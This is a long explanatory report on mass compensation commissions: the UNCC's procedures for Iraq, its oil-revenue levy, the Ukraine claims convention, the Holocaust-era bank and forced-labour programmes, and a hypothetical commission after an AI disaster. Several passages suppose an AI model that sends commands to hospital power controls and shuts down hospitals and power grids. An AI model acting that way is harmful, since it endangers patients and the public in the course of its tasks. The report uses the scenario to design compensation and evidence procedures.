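If household surveys found thousands of extra deaths after an AI disaster, the developer paying compensation for those deaths would want to see the data and bring in its own statisticians. Iraq could rarely check claims this way at the UNCC.

### What Iraq could and could not do

The UNCC's designers knew the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal well and wanted to avoid its faults. McGovern lists among these faults the tribunal's slowness and its party-appointed judges, who could obstruct cases. The UNCC therefore had no Iraqi commissioners, and its panels investigated claims themselves instead of relying on arguments from two sides.

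Under the UNCC's 1992 procedural rules, Iraq regularly received only summaries of the claims. These were "article 16 reports", in which the Executive Secretary, who ran the UNCC's staff, described the legal and factual issues in groups of claims. Iraq had 30 days to comment on reports about the smaller individual claims and 90 days for the rest. De Silva explains that for individual losses, Iraq could otherwise respond only to selected sample cases. Panels could hold hearings on company and government claims, and could give Iraq longer to respond to claims they classified as large and complex.

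Iraq received the panel's full report only after the outcome was settled, and it could not appeal. In a typical decision by the UN Compensation Commission (2001), the Governing Council approved the awards and then asked the Executive Secretary to send Iraq a copy of the report.

Iraq also had difficulty paying for a defence. Sanctions had frozen its foreign assets, and the Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil from 1996, did not allow it to spend the proceeds on lawyers. Iraq still managed to hire lawyers in Geneva. The UNCC paid its own staff and experts with Iraqi oil money but at first contributed nothing to Iraq's defence.

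Iraq's rights eventually grew, but mainly in the environmental claims:

| | Individual claims | Company and government claims under the 1992 rules | Later environmental claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 16 reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claim files | Selected samples | If the panel sent them | Yes, with supporting studies |
| Hearings | No | If the panel held one | Yes |
| UNCC money for experts | No | No | Yes |
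| Visits to damaged sites | No | No | No |
| Appeal | No | No | No |

### An early test: the burning oil wells

The first large company claim showed that a panel could hear Iraq properly if it chose to. The Kuwait Oil Company sought about $950 million for the work of putting out the burning wells and bringing them under control. The panel let Iraq respond in writing and at a hearing, and in late 1996 it recommended awarding about $610 million.

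Iraq argued that coalition bombing had caused some of the oil-well fires in Kuwait. This argument could not help much, because Iraq was liable under the UNCC's rules for damage from either side's military operations. At a hearing, Iraq could dispute the facts and the cost, but not the rules, which the Governing Council had already written.

### Money and experts for the environmental claims

Iraq's position improved after the UN Compensation Commission's *Decision concerning the review of current UNCC procedures* (2000). According to de Silva, the changes that year made hearings compulsory for environmental claims and provided money for Iraq to hire experts. The Governing Council settled the funding arrangement in June 2001, which was too late to help with the first two groups of environmental claims.

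From the third group of claims onwards, Iraq's lawyers could request documents. They also received the environmental studies that other governments had submitted and those governments' answers to the panel's questions. Other UNCC panels had not normally shared such answers. Iraq's experts could meet the panel's experts, but they never gained the right to inspect the damage in neighbouring countries.

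In July 2004 the UN Compensation Commission's *Decision concerning the continuation of technical assistance to Iraq* provided $4 million to help Iraq respond to the last two groups of claims. This was a modest budget, given that the claims included $19.9 billion for public health in Saudi Arabia. The money came from the commission's operating reserve, so Iraqi oil revenue in effect paid for both the commission's experts and Iraq's.

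De Silva says the quality of Iraq's submissions improved markedly. The panel upheld some of Iraq's objections when governments tried to increase their claims. Iraq's scientific criticisms sometimes matched the views of the panel's experts, and the panel then ruled against the claimants. The panel might have reached the same view without Iraq's experts, so their influence on those outcomes is hard to judge.

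The change was partly political. Iraq had needed a proper defence since 1991 but got one only when it had more support from other governments. France and Russia had opposed the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, and after the 2003 invasion the United States and Britain also supported a larger role for the new Iraqi government. De Silva gives much of the credit to the panel and its legal team, who pressed for more Iraqi participation despite resistance from the Governing Council and the UNCC's managers. He belonged to that team, but his account is unflattering to the UNCC.

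Even then, environmental awards made up only about a tenth of the money the UNCC awarded.

### Whether the process was fair

Michael Schneider, a lawyer for Iraq, complained in 1998 that Iraq had no right to be told about the claims against it and had still not heard of some of them years later. *Due Process and the Iraq Sanctions* (Gordon, 2016) uses his account to argue that the UNCC lacked due process, meaning a fair chance for a respondent to know and answer the case against it.

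Gordon objects that the closed process made the awards less reliable and excluded Iraq, which had to pay them. Ordinary Iraqis bore much of the cost, because the United Nations Compensation Commission took 25 to 30 percent of oil revenue that would otherwise have paid for food, medicine and spare parts for public services. She also thinks powerful governments kept the process closed to protect their economic and political interests.

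Her evidence for a deliberate plan is much stronger for the separate UN committee that blocked imports to Iraq than for the UNCC. She also overlooks the changes that began in 2000. But de Silva's study of the environmental claims partly supports her, because it found that governments and UNCC managers sometimes used procedural rules to pursue political goals.

David Caron and Brian Morris defended the UNCC in a 2002 article subtitled "Practical Justice, Not Retribution". They saw it as closer to an administrative agency than a court. The Security Council had already settled Iraq's liability, and the remaining work was a huge fact-finding exercise in which independent commissioners and staff verified the losses. Caron was a commissioner himself, though not on the panel that handled the oil-well claim.

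Van Houtte, who had also worked for the UNCC, and Yi make a similar argument. They point out that the UNCC's 59 commissioners came from 40 countries, none of them Iraq or Kuwait, and could have no financial interest in the claims they decided. They also count the Governing Council's approval of every award as a safeguard for independence. Critics saw that approval as part of the problem because it gave a body of governments the final say on how much Iraq should pay.

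Other commissions made different choices about who should be heard. Bosnia's property commission, which handled claims to about 319,000 homes and other properties after the war there, did not invite the occupants to take part. Kosovo's commission notified occupants and let them respond. Van Houtte and Yi accept that giving every claimant a hearing would make a mass-claims programme too slow and expensive.

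This defence works well for the $2,500 departure payments, because Iraq could have gained little by contesting a million small claims individually, and the delay would have been very long. It works less well for awards worth hundreds of millions of dollars, where a hearing costs almost nothing compared with the award.

Independent staff can also miss facts that only the respondent knows. In the Egyptian workers' claim, the panel learned from Iraq's bank records which transfers were in dispute.

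### What the gap between claims and awards proves

Claimants sought $352.5 billion from Iraq through the UNCC and were awarded $52.4 billion, or 15 percent. The size of the reduction is good evidence that the panels examined the claims seriously rather than approving whatever claimants asked for, but it does not show that $52.4 billion was the right amount.

Suppose a government lost $100 million, claimed $1 billion and received $150 million. The panel has cut the claim by 85 percent, but Iraq still pays 50 percent too much. If the government had lost $300 million, the same award would cover only half its loss.

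Awards also varied widely around the 15 percent average, with individuals receiving 37 percent of what they sought and governments and international organisations only about 6 percent.

Errors in a few large awards could make the total badly wrong. According to Gordon, the UNCC awarded Kuwait's state oil company $15.9 billion, which the commentator Thomas Stauffer thought overstated the damage by at least $12 billion. Gordon doesn't test Stauffer's estimate, but if it is right, the overstatement made up nearly a quarter of everything the UNCC told Iraq to pay.

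Iraq also complained to the Security Council in 2001 that the UN Compensation Commission (UNCC) had paid claimants twice in 575 cases. Duplicates did get through, and the UNCC's *Tenth Report of the Executive Secretary Pursuant to Article 41* (2000) corrected awards for departure claims that included them. The UNCC issued 38 such reports in ten years, which shows that its staff kept looking for mistakes, but Iraq could not search most of the files itself.

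Better evidence would come from having an independent team review a random sample of decided claims and letting both sides argue about them. A future commission could do this while it was still working, so that it could correct its method before paying everyone.

### Russia's rights under the Ukraine Convention

The Ukraine Convention offers Russia a larger role than Iraq had, but only if Russia joins and accepts responsibility for the damage. As a member, it could attend meetings of the commission's Council and state its position, but it could not vote on awards.

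The text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office does not specify whether Russia would see claim files, have time to reply or attend hearings. The Council must write rules on Russia's participation as soon as Russia expresses an interest in joining. All members of the Assembly must agree to those rules, so a single government could delay them.

Russia could also ask to become an observer, which would not require the declaration of responsibility. Observers can speak and submit statements in the Assembly only if it invites them. Panels of commissioners, rather than the Assembly, do most of the work on claims.

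If Russia does not take part, the convention gives it no specific right to answer claims and provides only for "appropriate procedural safeguards" in general terms. Iraq, though hostile to the UNCC, at least received the article 16 reports.

The commission's decisions will be final, and the convention makes no exception for decisions made before Russia joins. Russia therefore has a reason to join early, but it may fear having to honour thousands of awards it had no chance to contest. An AI commission should avoid this problem by letting the developer defend itself without first admitting that it caused the disaster.

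### Why a commission needs the developer

The commission in the AI example would need the developer's help to find out what happened. Logs might show that the AI model sent a command to a hospital's power controls, but the developer's engineers may be the only people who know whether that version of the model could have sent it by itself. They might also know that the hospital had changed the model's settings, which nobody else would think to check.

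Excluding the developer could also make the awards harder to collect. The forty governments could pass laws to enforce awards within their territories, but their courts might still ask whether the developer had received a fair hearing.

A judge at the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal let Avco, an American company, prove its claims with audited summaries instead of thousands of invoices. After he left, the Tribunal rejected much of the claim because the invoices were missing, and Avco owed money to Iranian companies as a result. In 1992 an American appeals court refused to enforce the award because Avco had not been able to present its case. The Tribunal later held the United States responsible for the court's refusal.

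Security Council backing might not stop courts from blocking enforcement of a commission's awards if the respondent was never heard. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled a freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, even though the EU had imposed it to carry out Security Council resolutions. Nobody had told him the evidence against him or let him answer it. An AI developer could make a similar argument if a government seized its bank accounts to pay a commission's awards without first hearing its defence.

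A developer cannot avoid paying simply by refusing to take part. Courts often enforce judgments against defendants who knew about a case and stayed away, so the commission should keep proof that it notified the developer and gave it a real chance to respond.

### A graded procedure

The developer should have a full hearing on whether its model caused the failures, because nobody will have settled that question in advance, as the Security Council did for Iraq. After that, its rights could depend on the type and size of the claim:

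| Claims | What the developer would see | How it could respond |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25 million small claims | Payment rules, sampling plan and a random set of anonymised files | Comment on the rules and dispute files in the random set |
| 210,000 deaths and injuries | Medical criteria, estimates of expected deaths and anonymised samples | One hearing on the shared questions, and written replies on unusually large claims |
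| 49,500 smaller firms | Valuation formulas and a random set of files | Comment on the formulas and dispute files in the random set |
| 500 largest firms and 40 governments | The complete claim file | Written defence, its own experts, site visits and a hearing |

Suppose examiners find 800 of 1,000 randomly chosen small claims valid, and the commission then gives all 1,000 to the developer. The developer disputes 60 of the 800, and an independent panel agrees with it on 30. The estimated share of valid claims falls from 80 to 77 percent. Across 6.25 million claims, that is 187,500 fewer valid claims, or $375 million. The developer has had a real effect on the total by disputing only 60 files, and the commission can tighten its rules before it pays anyone.

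Large claims require a much fuller hearing. If a government said the AI model had destroyed its power grid, the developer's engineers should be able to inspect the equipment. Iraq could not inspect the oiled beaches and marshes in the claims against it. If the government worried about revealing weaknesses in its grid to a foreign company, an independent inspector could visit instead, with questions from both sides.

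A developer could also use these rights to delay payment. The commission should therefore set firm deadlines and make interim payments on any part of a claim that the developer accepts. If a government claims $2.5 billion and the developer accepts $1 billion, the government could receive 20 percent of the accepted amount, or $200 million, while the two sides argue about the remaining $1.5 billion.

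### Protecting trade secrets

The developer may not want to show claimants its source code or model weights, the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. Some of its reasons would be legitimate, especially since someone could misuse a stolen copy of a model that had shut down hospitals and power grids.

The commission could appoint independent experts to examine the model in a secure room at the developer's offices. They could run the version the hospital was using, give it the same instructions and see whether it sent the same command. Since AI models can respond differently to the same instructions, the experts would need to repeat the test many times, and one harmless result would not clear the developer. Claimants would receive the experts' findings and could question the experts, but would not receive a copy of the model.

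The developer should not be able to rely on evidence that it refuses to show these experts. Otherwise it could claim that a secret log proved its innocence, and nobody could check the claim. Governments and firms should be able to protect their secrets in the same way.

### Correcting mistakes without reopening everything

A complete ban on appeals makes errors permanent, but a full right of appeal could delay payments for years. The commission could allow either side to ask for a review within 60 days if:

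- it had made a calculation error or paid someone twice;
- it had denied one side a promised opportunity to respond;
- important new evidence had appeared that nobody could reasonably have found earlier.

Other commissions have managed some form of review. Van Houtte and Yi note that Bosnia's property commission reconsidered decisions when someone produced new evidence. The commission for unpaid Holocaust-era life insurance received 91,558 claims and about 2,200 appeals, or roughly one appeal for every 42 claims. At that rate, 6.25 million small claims would produce about 150,000 appeals. If each appeal took as long as an original claim, 1,000 examiners could decide them all in about eight weeks.

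For small claims, the developer should be able to seek review of a rule or formula but not of individual awards. Commissioners who did not adopt the rule or formula should handle the review, because people are often slow to see their own mistakes.

### If the developer has no reason to fight

A developer that will lose all $40 billion of its reachable assets anyway may not bother to contest claims, and its managers might prefer to save their legal fees.

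The other claimants would have reason to object to invalid claims. If the commission mistakenly accepted $10 billion of them, payments would fall from 20 cents on the dollar to about 19, and those with valid claims would lose $1.9 billion in total. But a single market trader would have too little at stake to hire an engineer to check a foreign government's claim for a new power grid.

The commission should therefore appoint an independent lawyer to challenge doubtful claims if the developer does not. This lawyer would need a budget to hire engineers, doctors and accountants, much as the UNCC eventually paid for Iraq's experts. The money would have to come from the $40 billion, but every $1 billion of invalid claims the lawyer exposed would free about $190 million for the remaining claimants.

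## Iraqi oil revenue and the limits of what a state can pay

Revenue from Iraq's oil exports funded almost everything the UNCC did, including the experts who helped Iraq dispute claims. The commission received about 2.7 million claims for $352.5 billion, accepted about 1.5 million of them and awarded $52.4 billion. *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (Gaffey, 2022) reports that Iraq finished paying on 13 January 2022, more than 31 years after it invaded Kuwait.

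Individuals brought 99.7 percent of the successful claims but won only $11.9 billion. Companies won $26.4 billion, and governments and international organisations $14.1 billion. Almost four-fifths of the money went to claims that Kuwait filed.

### From an oil cargo to a claimant

If a cargo of Iraqi crude sold for $10 million in 1999 under the Oil-for-Food Programme, the buyer paid the money into a UN-controlled escrow account, and the UN divided it by fixed percentages. The Compensation Fund got $3 million. Another $6.6 million bought food, medicine and other civilian supplies for Iraq, and most of the remaining $400,000 went to UN costs and weapons inspections. The UNCC then sent the Fund's money to the governments that had filed successful claims, and they paid the claimants.

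The Governing Council had designed a different system in 1991 for use once sanctions ended. Under the UN Compensation Commission's *Arrangements for Ensuring Payments to the Compensation Fund* (1991), Iraq would find its own buyers, but each buyer would need a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) made out to the escrow account. The account's manager would send the Fund its percentage and Iraq the rest.

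Much of the plan aimed to prevent evasion. Iraq might sell oil cheaply on paper and secretly collect the difference, so UNCC agents would compare the sale price with the market price and could stop a tanker from loading. Neighbouring countries would send customs documents for oil that left by truck. If Iraq swapped oil for goods, it would first have to pay the Fund's share in cash. The worry about prices was reasonable, because a UN inquiry led by Paul Volcker later found that Iraq had collected illegal surcharges from Oil-for-Food buyers.

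Iraq's creditors might also try to seize a payment. Under the plan, the buyer owed the money to the UN account, not to Iraq, so creditors had no debt to Iraq to seize.

### How the Secretary-General arrived at 30 percent

Resolution 687 required the levy to take account of the Iraqi people's needs, Iraq's capacity to pay, its foreign debts and its economy. The Secretary-General, Pérez de Cuéllar (1991), did the sums in *Lettre datée du 30 mai 1991*. He expected Iraq to export 2.85 million barrels a day by 1993 at $20.04 each:

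2.85 million × $20.04 × 365 = about $21 billion a year

UN Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar estimated that civilian imports would take about 48 percent of Iraq's oil revenue and debt payments about 22 percent. He proposed the remaining 30 percent as the most Iraq should pay in compensation in any year. The United States wanted 50 percent, according to MEES's *De Cuellar Wants Iraq to Pay 30% of Oil Revenues for Compensation* (1991). In August the UN Security Council (1991) adopted the 30 percent ceiling in Resolution 705.

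The three shares add up to 100 percent, so the calculation left no margin for error. If oil had sold for 20 percent less, Iraq would have earned $16.8 billion. The levy was a percentage of revenue, so it would have fallen to $5 billion, but food, other imports and debt would still have cost $14.7 billion, leaving Iraq $2.9 billion short.

Iraq objected in its *Lettre datée du 7 juin 1991* (1991) that the Secretary-General was using a forecast for 1993 to set payments for 1991 and 1992. It expected about $13 billion from oil over those two years, while the Secretary-General's own figure for civilian imports was $16 billion. Iraq also needed $7 billion to repair water systems, power lines, roads and other infrastructure, and it asked for five years without deductions. Iraq had reason to understate its income, but it was right that the 1993 forecast did not fit 1991 and 1992.

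Nobody granted the five years. In practice Iraq paid almost nothing until the end of 1996 anyway, because it was not selling oil.

### The years without sales and the later rates

In August and September 1991 the Security Council offered to let Iraq sell limited amounts of oil to pay for food and other needs. Iraq declined, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *In Brief* (2003). The Council then authorised states to hand over Iraqi oil money they had frozen, but by 1994 less than $160 million had reached the escrow account (United Nations, 1994). Thirty percent of that would be less than $48 million, while the UNCC was about to approve some $200 million of awards.

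Iraq accepted a new offer in May 1996, partly because its government feared unrest as living standards fell, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). The first oil left on 15 December. A month later the Fund received $20 million, and the United Nations (1997) expected it to grow enough to pay $2,500 each to a first group of 57,000 people.

The rate then changed several times:

| Period | Share of oil proceeds | Decision |
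|---|---:|---|
| December 1996 to December 2000 | 30% | Resolution 986, using the rate from Resolution 705 |
| December 2000 to May 2003 | 25% | Resolution 1330 |
| May 2003 to September 2014 | 5% | Resolution 1483, confirmed by Resolution 1956 in 2010 |
| October 2014 to December 2017 | 0% | Governing Council decisions 272, 273 and 274 |
| 2018 | 0.5% | Governing Council decision 276 |
| 2019 | 1.5% | Governing Council decision 276 |
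| 2020 to January 2022 | 3% | Governing Council decision 276 |

The Security Council made the first cut to leave more money for Iraqis' humanitarian needs. It made the second after the American-led invasion, in the resolution that lifted the sanctions. In December 2014 Iraq asked to suspend payments for a year because it was fighting Islamic State, and Kuwait supported the request. The Governing Council backdated the suspension to October and extended it twice.

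Iraq paid more compensation at the low rates than at the high ones, because it was exporting much more oil at higher prices. In 2006 it still owed almost $32.2 billion, according to the GAO's *United Nations* (2006), a report by the US Congress's auditors. It later paid all of that at rates of no more than 5 percent, so at least three-fifths of the compensation came after the big cut in the rate.

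By October 2013 only one award was unpaid, and Iraq owed $8.9 billion on it. The state-owned Kuwait Petroleum Corporation had won this award of $14.7 billion in 2000 for lost oil production and sales, according to UN News' *UN panel pays out over $1.2 billion in reparations*. Gordon puts the award at $15.9 billion. The last payment, in January 2022, was $629,324,488.

The UNCC says it paid its awards in full, but it paid no interest. The Governing Council had decided in 1992 that claimants would receive interest after their principal, and left the method of calculating it for later. In 2005 the Council dropped the plan, largely for lack of money. Discounted at 3 percent a year, a dollar awarded in 2000 and paid in January 2022 was worth about 54 cents at the time of the award.

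### Why the payments continued

Oil made Iraq unusually easy to collect from. The country had almost no other export, oil always had buyers, and large shipments needed pipelines and terminals that inspectors could watch. Until 2003, buyers paid the UN directly for oil sold through the Oil-for-Food Programme, so Iraq could not fall behind on the compensation owed from those sales.

The Security Council could make paying compensation a condition of exporting oil, but it could not force Iraq to export. For more than five years, Saddam Hussein chose to sell almost no oil legally rather than accept the UN's terms, so the claimants had to wait. Iraq also sold oil to its neighbours outside the UN's oil-for-food programme, and none of that money reached the Compensation Fund.

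After 2003 Iraq had more control over its revenue and could have resisted payment more easily. Resolution 1483 bound every later Iraqi government to pay 5 percent of its oil revenue unless that government and the Governing Council agreed otherwise. This exception let Iraq stop paying for three years without breaking its obligations. Iraq resumed payments in 2018, probably because 0.5 percent cost it little and because finishing them would end one of the last UN measures remaining from the invasion of Kuwait.

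### What the levy cost Iraqis

The harm done by the levy is hard to separate from that of the wider sanctions. Living standards collapsed between 1991 and 1995, when the levy collected almost nothing. Sanctions, war damage and the Iraqi government's refusal to sell oil for food caused most of the collapse.

The levy mattered more in 1997. The Security Council allowed Iraq to sell $2 billion of oil every six months, and $600 million of it went to the Fund. That was about $27 per person in a population of roughly 22 million, compared with about $60 per person for humanitarian supplies. The monthly food ration had provided only about 1,200 kilocalories a day in 1996. Raising the limit to about $2.9 billion would have left $2 billion after the levy, but the Council did not raise it until 1998.

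Iraq exported $65 billion of oil under the Oil-for-Food Programme, and $46 billion of the proceeds went to humanitarian work, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Oil-for-Food Programme Status of Funds* (2003). The Compensation Fund probably received about $17 billion, more than the value of all the food and medicine that had reached Iraq by March 2003 (a little over $15 billion).

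The comparison makes the levy look somewhat worse than it was. When the programme ended in November 2003, suppliers had delivered only $31 billion of the $46 billion in goods that the UN had approved. In the later years, both a lack of money and slow contracts and deliveries limited supplies. Conditions also improved while Iraq was paying the levy. By 2002 the ration had nearly doubled, and child malnutrition in the centre and south had fallen by half.

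A separate objection is that the wrong people paid. Saddam Hussein lost power in 2003, and most Iraqis alive in January 2022 had not been born when he invaded Kuwait. Graefrath called the scheme a form of "organized enslavement" of the Iraqi population and thought it restricted their right to self-determination.

The usual argument for making Iraq keep paying after Saddam Hussein fell is that a state keeps its debts when its government changes. Otherwise victims would bear the loss whenever a dictator fell, and Kuwaiti families who had lost their homes were no more responsible for the war than Iraqi children were. This argument is good for the individual awards but weaker for the last $8.9 billion, which went to the state oil company of a much richer country. By contrast, the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, agreed in 2004 to cancel 80 percent of the debts Iraq owed its members.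 Kuwait supported delays to its oil company's award, but Iraq still had to pay all of it.

### Whether a state can owe more than it can pay

The Treaty of Versailles, which set the terms of peace with Germany in 1919, shaped much of the later debate about how much a state can pay. It recognised that Germany lacked the resources to repair all the damage from the First World War. A Reparation Commission had to review Germany's capacity to pay. It could give Germany more time, but could cancel part of the debt only if the Allied governments agreed. In 1921 the Allies set the total at 132 billion gold marks, with yearly payments of 2 billion marks plus 26 percent of the value of German exports. Germany fell behind, and France and Belgium occupied its industrial Ruhr region in 1923. By the time payments ended in 1932, Germany had paid around 20 billion marks, according to most estimates.

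Critics of the UNCC saw the same faults in it as in German reparations. Graefrath mentions the open-ended total, the threat of force and Iraq's small role in deciding claims, and recalls that German nationalists had used reparations as propaganda. The comparison is less convincing for the yearly payments, because Germany owed 2 billion marks even in a bad year, while Iraq owed nothing on oil it did not sell.

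The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts statements of international law, proposed a general limit on reparation in its 1996 draft on state responsibility. The draft said that reparation must never deprive a population of "its own means of subsistence", a phrase from the UN's 1966 human rights covenants. Critics thought states could use the clause to avoid paying for their wrongs, and the Commission left it out of the final version in 2001. A state in extreme difficulty can still plead necessity, but this excuses it from paying only while the emergency lasts.

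The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission had to consider how much a state can pay in 2009, because both countries were very poor. It awarded Ethiopia $174.0 million and Eritrea $161.5 million, plus $2.1 million for individual Eritreans, according to Opinio Juris' *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission Awards Final Damages* (2009). Offsetting these amounts would have left Eritrea owing Ethiopia about $10.5 million.

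The commission concluded that the awards would not prevent either government from meeting its people's basic needs, so it did not decide whether human rights law required a cap. It did say it had taken the two countries' poverty into account, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Panel gives Ethiopia, Eritrea damages over war* (2009). Poverty may therefore have lowered some of the awards, but the commission did not say by how much.

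The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, also avoided the question in 2022. It ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) $325 million for harm during the war of 1998 to 2003. The DRC had originally asked for $11 billion, according to DW's *ICJ orders Uganda to pay $325 million in reparations to DRC* (2022). Uganda had to pay $65 million every September from 2022 to 2026, with 6 percent annual interest on late payments.

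According to The Independent (Uganda)'s *ICJ orders Uganda to pay $325 million in DRC case*, the court did not decide whether a state's finances should affect what it owes, because it was satisfied that Uganda could afford both the total and the instalments. The DRC received about 3 percent of its original demand largely because it could not prove many of its losses or connect them to Uganda's conduct.

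International law therefore has no settled rule limiting what a state owes to what it can pay. The two tribunals could leave the question open because their awards were small enough to pay. A commission that awarded a poor country's victims several times the annual budget of the liable neighbour would find the question harder to avoid.

### Capping the debt or capping the yearly payment

If a respondent cannot pay everything it owes, a commission can reduce the total or limit how much the respondent pays each year. Iraq got a yearly limit but no reduction in the total.

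In the AI example, $160 billion of valid losses would remain after the commission had paid out the $40 billion it can reach at once. Suppose that someone could pay $8 billion a year towards this. The table assumes one payment at the end of each year and uses a 3 percent rate to work out what the payments are worth today:

| Rule | Years of payments | Total paid | Worth today |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
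| Full debt, no interest | 20 | $160 billion | $119 billion |
| Full debt, 3 percent interest | 31 | $248 billion | $160 billion |
| Debt capped at $80 billion, no interest | 10 | $80 billion | $68 billion |

The yearly limit protects the respondent from a payment it cannot make, but victims have to wait, and some will die before they are paid. Without interest, they also lose about a quarter of the value of their awards, even though nobody has formally cut the awards. Interest solves that problem only if the rate is low enough. At 5 percent, the interest on $160 billion is $8 billion a year, so the respondent would pay forever without reducing the debt.

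Victims lose much more compensation under a cap on the debt, but the respondent knows when its payments will end. That may help it borrow and rebuild, and its citizens do not spend their lives paying for an earlier government's crime.

A yearly limit is usually the better choice for a state because nobody can predict what it will be able to afford in 20 years. In 2003 the Governing Council expected so little income that it limited payments to $200 million a quarter. At that pace, the $32.2 billion that Iraq owed in 2006 would have taken 40 years to pay. Iraq paid it in 16, including more than three years in which it paid nothing. If the Council had cut the debt in 2003 to what Iraq then seemed able to afford, claimants would have lost billions that Iraq was later able to pay. A treaty could still protect the population by suspending payments whenever revenue fell below the cost of food, medicine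 and other basic needs.

A company is a riskier debtor than a state because it can go bankrupt and disappear. If the payer in the AI example had an even chance of collapsing after five years, its promise of $8 billion a year for 20 years would be worth only about $78 billion on average. Victims would do slightly better to accept $80 billion in cash immediately instead.

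## Company-funded programmes for Holocaust-era and forced-labour claims

Companies that offer victims immediate cash usually want something in return. In the late 1990s, Swiss banks, German manufacturers and European insurers agreed to pay for harm done more than fifty years earlier. No court had ordered them to, but they wanted to end lawsuits.

### Why companies paid after fifty years

Survivors had tried to sue much earlier. The London Debt Agreement of 1953 postponed claims arising from the war until a final settlement of German reparations. German courts used the agreement to dismiss forced labourers' lawsuits against companies, according to the *Order of the First Senate of 7 December 2004* (2004) of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG). In 1966 an American court dismissed a case against IG Farben, a chemical company that had used prisoners from Auschwitz. The court thought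 that some 200,000 claims from wartime Europe would be "too complicated, too costly" to decide.

Thirty years later Edward Korman, a judge in Brooklyn, took a different view. Lawyers had filed class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group, against Swiss banks that had kept the money of Holocaust victims. Korman encouraged the two sides to settle. *Final Report on the Swiss Banks Holocaust Settlement Distribution Process* (Gribetz and Reig, 2019) describes how the banks were already in trouble with the public. The banks' own survey in 1996 had found only 775 dormant accounts, and in January 1997 it emerged that the Union Bank of Switzerland was shredding wartime documents.

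American state and city officials also threatened to stop doing business with Swiss banks. The banks took these threats seriously enough that the settlement required seventeen Jewish organisations to promise not to support sanctions or further lawsuits, and allowed the banks to cancel if any of them refused.

The criticism of Switzerland worried other governments. Stuart Eizenstat, the chief American negotiator, thought it had led Germany, Austria and France to seek settlements for their own companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Holocaust-Era Insurance Claims*. Three of the resulting programmes were:

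| | Swiss banks settlement | German foundation | Insurance commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Two banks | The government and about 6,500 companies and individuals | About 80 insurers |
| Amount | $1.25 billion | DM 10.1 billion (about €5.2 billion) | $550 million |
| People paid | 458,400 | 1.66 million | 48,263 offers |
| From agreement to closure | 1998 to 2020 | 2000 to 2007 | 1998 to 2007 |

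The totals overlap, because $350 million of the insurance money came through the German agreement.

### The Swiss banks and their missing records

A Claims Resolution Tribunal in Zurich had started work on dormant accounts before the settlement. It decided 9,918 claims to 2,308 accounts in three and a half years and distributed 65 million Swiss francs, according to van Houtte and Yi. Korman then gave the tribunal a much larger task.

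Auditors led by Paul Volcker found that Swiss banks had held 6.8 million accounts between 1933 and 1945, and that no records survived for 2.7 million of them. The auditors identified about 36,000 accounts that had probably or possibly belonged to victims. Claimants named 415,000 relatives who might have owned an account. A computer search produced 1.5 million possible matches, which the tribunal's staff had to check.

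The court relaxed the standard of proof because the banks had caused much of the difficulty. Swiss law required them to keep records for only ten years, so they had turned away families' enquiries and later destroyed the files. The tribunal dealt with the gaps in three ways:

- If a record showed that a victim had owned an account but not what had happened to the money, the tribunal presumed that the owner had never received it.
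- If the record gave no balance, or a suspiciously low one, it used an average for that type of account.
- If no record survived but the family's story was plausible, it recommended a fixed $7,250.

Only about 3,300 awards were for documented accounts, but they averaged $184,130 and made up nearly half of all the money paid. Gribetz and Reig, who managed the distribution for the court, gave bank accounts priority because an unpaid deposit is a simple breach of contract. The other claims depended on legal theories that no court had tested.

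About 198,000 former slave labourers received $1,450 each, on the presumption that profits from their work had passed through Switzerland. Another 4,158 people, refugees whom Switzerland had turned away or mistreated, received between $725 and $4,350 each. Nearly every victim had lost property to looting, and most of it was untraceable, so the court spent $256 million on food, medicine and home care for needy survivors instead of paying for individual losses.

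Critics thought the tribunal was slow and unfair. One wrote in The Forward's *Swiss Bank Claimants Deserve Better* that the tribunal had broken its own rules. *In Re Holocaust Victim Assets Litigation* (Korman, 2004) reported $151 million in payments to 1,934 account claimants, less than a fifth of the $800 million set aside for account claims. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York made the last payments in 2020, when a survivor born in 1930 would have been 90.

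Gribetz and Reig blame the delay largely on the destroyed records and on the Swiss authorities, who limited the tribunal's access to surviving files. They also rejected the quickest alternative, an equal payment to everyone. Dividing $1.25 billion among the 600,000 people who had returned a questionnaire would have given each about $2,100, and families with documented accounts would have recovered very little of their own money.

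### How the German foundation worked

Germany's foundation "Remembrance, Responsibility and Future" paid far more people in much less time. Parliament created it in August 2000, after talks that included victims' lawyers, German industry and the governments of the United States, Israel and five countries in central and eastern Europe. Government and industry each contributed half of the money, which made sense because the Nazi state had deported the workers and companies had profited from their labour.

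EVZ Foundation's *Ten Facts* counts about 6,500 companies and individuals that contributed to industry's half of the funding. Many of the companies had used forced labour, but others had not, and some were founded after the war. The Forward's *Survivors receive 401 million as slave labor comp* reports that only some had benefited from Jewish slave labour.

Firms without a wartime record had little to fear from a lawsuit, but any exporter could suffer if American customers turned against German products. Still, the law protected all German companies, so each firm could hope that others would pay. DW reports that the money was hard to raise.

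Taxpayers covered more than half of the cost because companies could deduct their donations from taxable income, as JTA notes. At a 40 percent tax rate, DM 5 billion in donations would have cost the companies DM 3 billion and the public DM 2 billion.

People the Nazis had held in concentration camps and similar places could receive up to DM 15,000 (about €7,700), and other forced labourers could receive up to DM 5,000. Under the law, applicants had to support their claims with documents, or with other credible evidence if no documents survived.

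Seven partner organisations received the applications and made the payments. Five were national foundations in Poland, the Czech Republic, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, so people there could apply in their own language to an office in their own country. Elsewhere, the Claims Conference, which negotiates for Jewish victims, handled Jewish applicants, and the International Organization for Migration handled most others. According to the Bundesarchiv, applicants had until the end of 2001 to apply and could send evidence later.

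Each partner organisation had a fixed budget and did not know how many people would qualify, so it paid in two instalments. The first was 35 or 50 percent of the maximum, and it paid the second after processing all its applications.

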